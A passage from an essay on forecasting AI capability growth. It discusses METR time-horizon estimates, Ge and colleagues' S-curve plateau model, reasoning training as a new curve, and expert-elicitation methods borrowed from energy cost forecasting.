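| METR's estimate | about 40 hours |

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 but not included in their data, had already reached about five hours. The plateau didn't arrive, and even the exponential forecast was too low by a factor of about four. METR has since changed its tasks, which makes the comparison inexact, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

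Ge and colleagues had presented the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and they were right that the data available in February couldn't rule it out. They also wrote that progress would level off only if there was no major breakthrough. That condition makes the model hard to refute, because its supporters can count any later acceleration as a breakthrough. In this case, there may have been one. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which mostly reflects base ability, began falling about seven times as fast in February 2026. If that measure is reliable, base ability had begun to improve quickly again 15 months after its growth had supposedly peaked.

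### Forecasting the next curve

The idea behind the two-part model is more useful than its dates. When one method reaches its limits, another can take over and keep the technology advancing. According to Ge and colleagues, AI improved at first because companies trained larger models on more data. As those gains slowed, companies began training models to reason, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and progress continued.

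Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several S-curves can look much like exponential growth until the last curve passes its midpoint, and then levels off. Their proof uses a simplified version in which all the curves are under way from the start, so the percentage growth rate can only fall as each one matures. But the growth rate of AI's time horizon has risen since 2024. A speed-up requires a new curve that starts from almost nothing, as reasoning does in the formula above.

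A new curve barely shows in the overall data until its steep part begins. Suppose reasoning can eventually multiply a model's time horizon by 31, so that γ₂ is 30. At 1% of its potential, reasoning multiplies the horizon by only 1.3, which is well within the error of a single METR estimate. At 50%, it multiplies the horizon by 16.

Someone who followed the methods could have had more warning. Researchers were already prompting models to reason step by step in 2022, more than two years before o1-preview. A forecaster couldn't have known from this when companies would learn to train for reasoning or how much it would help, but would have had good reason to give the upper end of the forecast more weight. Ge and colleagues write that whether to expect another breakthrough of this size "can only be answered by domain knowledge", so specialists and insiders would be more useful working on that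 question than guessing the next benchmark score.

Forecasters might do well to ignore the individual curves and extend the long-run trend. This assumes that new methods will keep arriving about as often as before, but forecasters don't have to name them. Simple trends forecast the costs of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies reasonably well, even though each technology had its own history of inventions and setbacks. Such forecasts will go wrong if methods begin to arrive faster, perhaps because AI helps to find them, or if researchers run out of ideas.

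Forecasters could combine the two approaches by asking specialists about a new method's properties instead of when a result will arrive. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes how Sievert and colleagues (2024) tested this in energy. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts were and how much each installation needed customising, then used the history of similar technologies to turn the ratings into rates of cost reduction. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs.

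In AI, the equivalent questions might be whether a computer can check the model's answers, whether a small trial of the method has already worked, and whether companies have enough computing power to scale it up. For reasoning training, the answer to at least the first question was yes in mathematics and programming, where many of the forecasters' largest misses occurred. Nobody yet has a table that converts such answers into rates of AI progress, and the first version would have very wide ranges because there are so few past methods to learn from.
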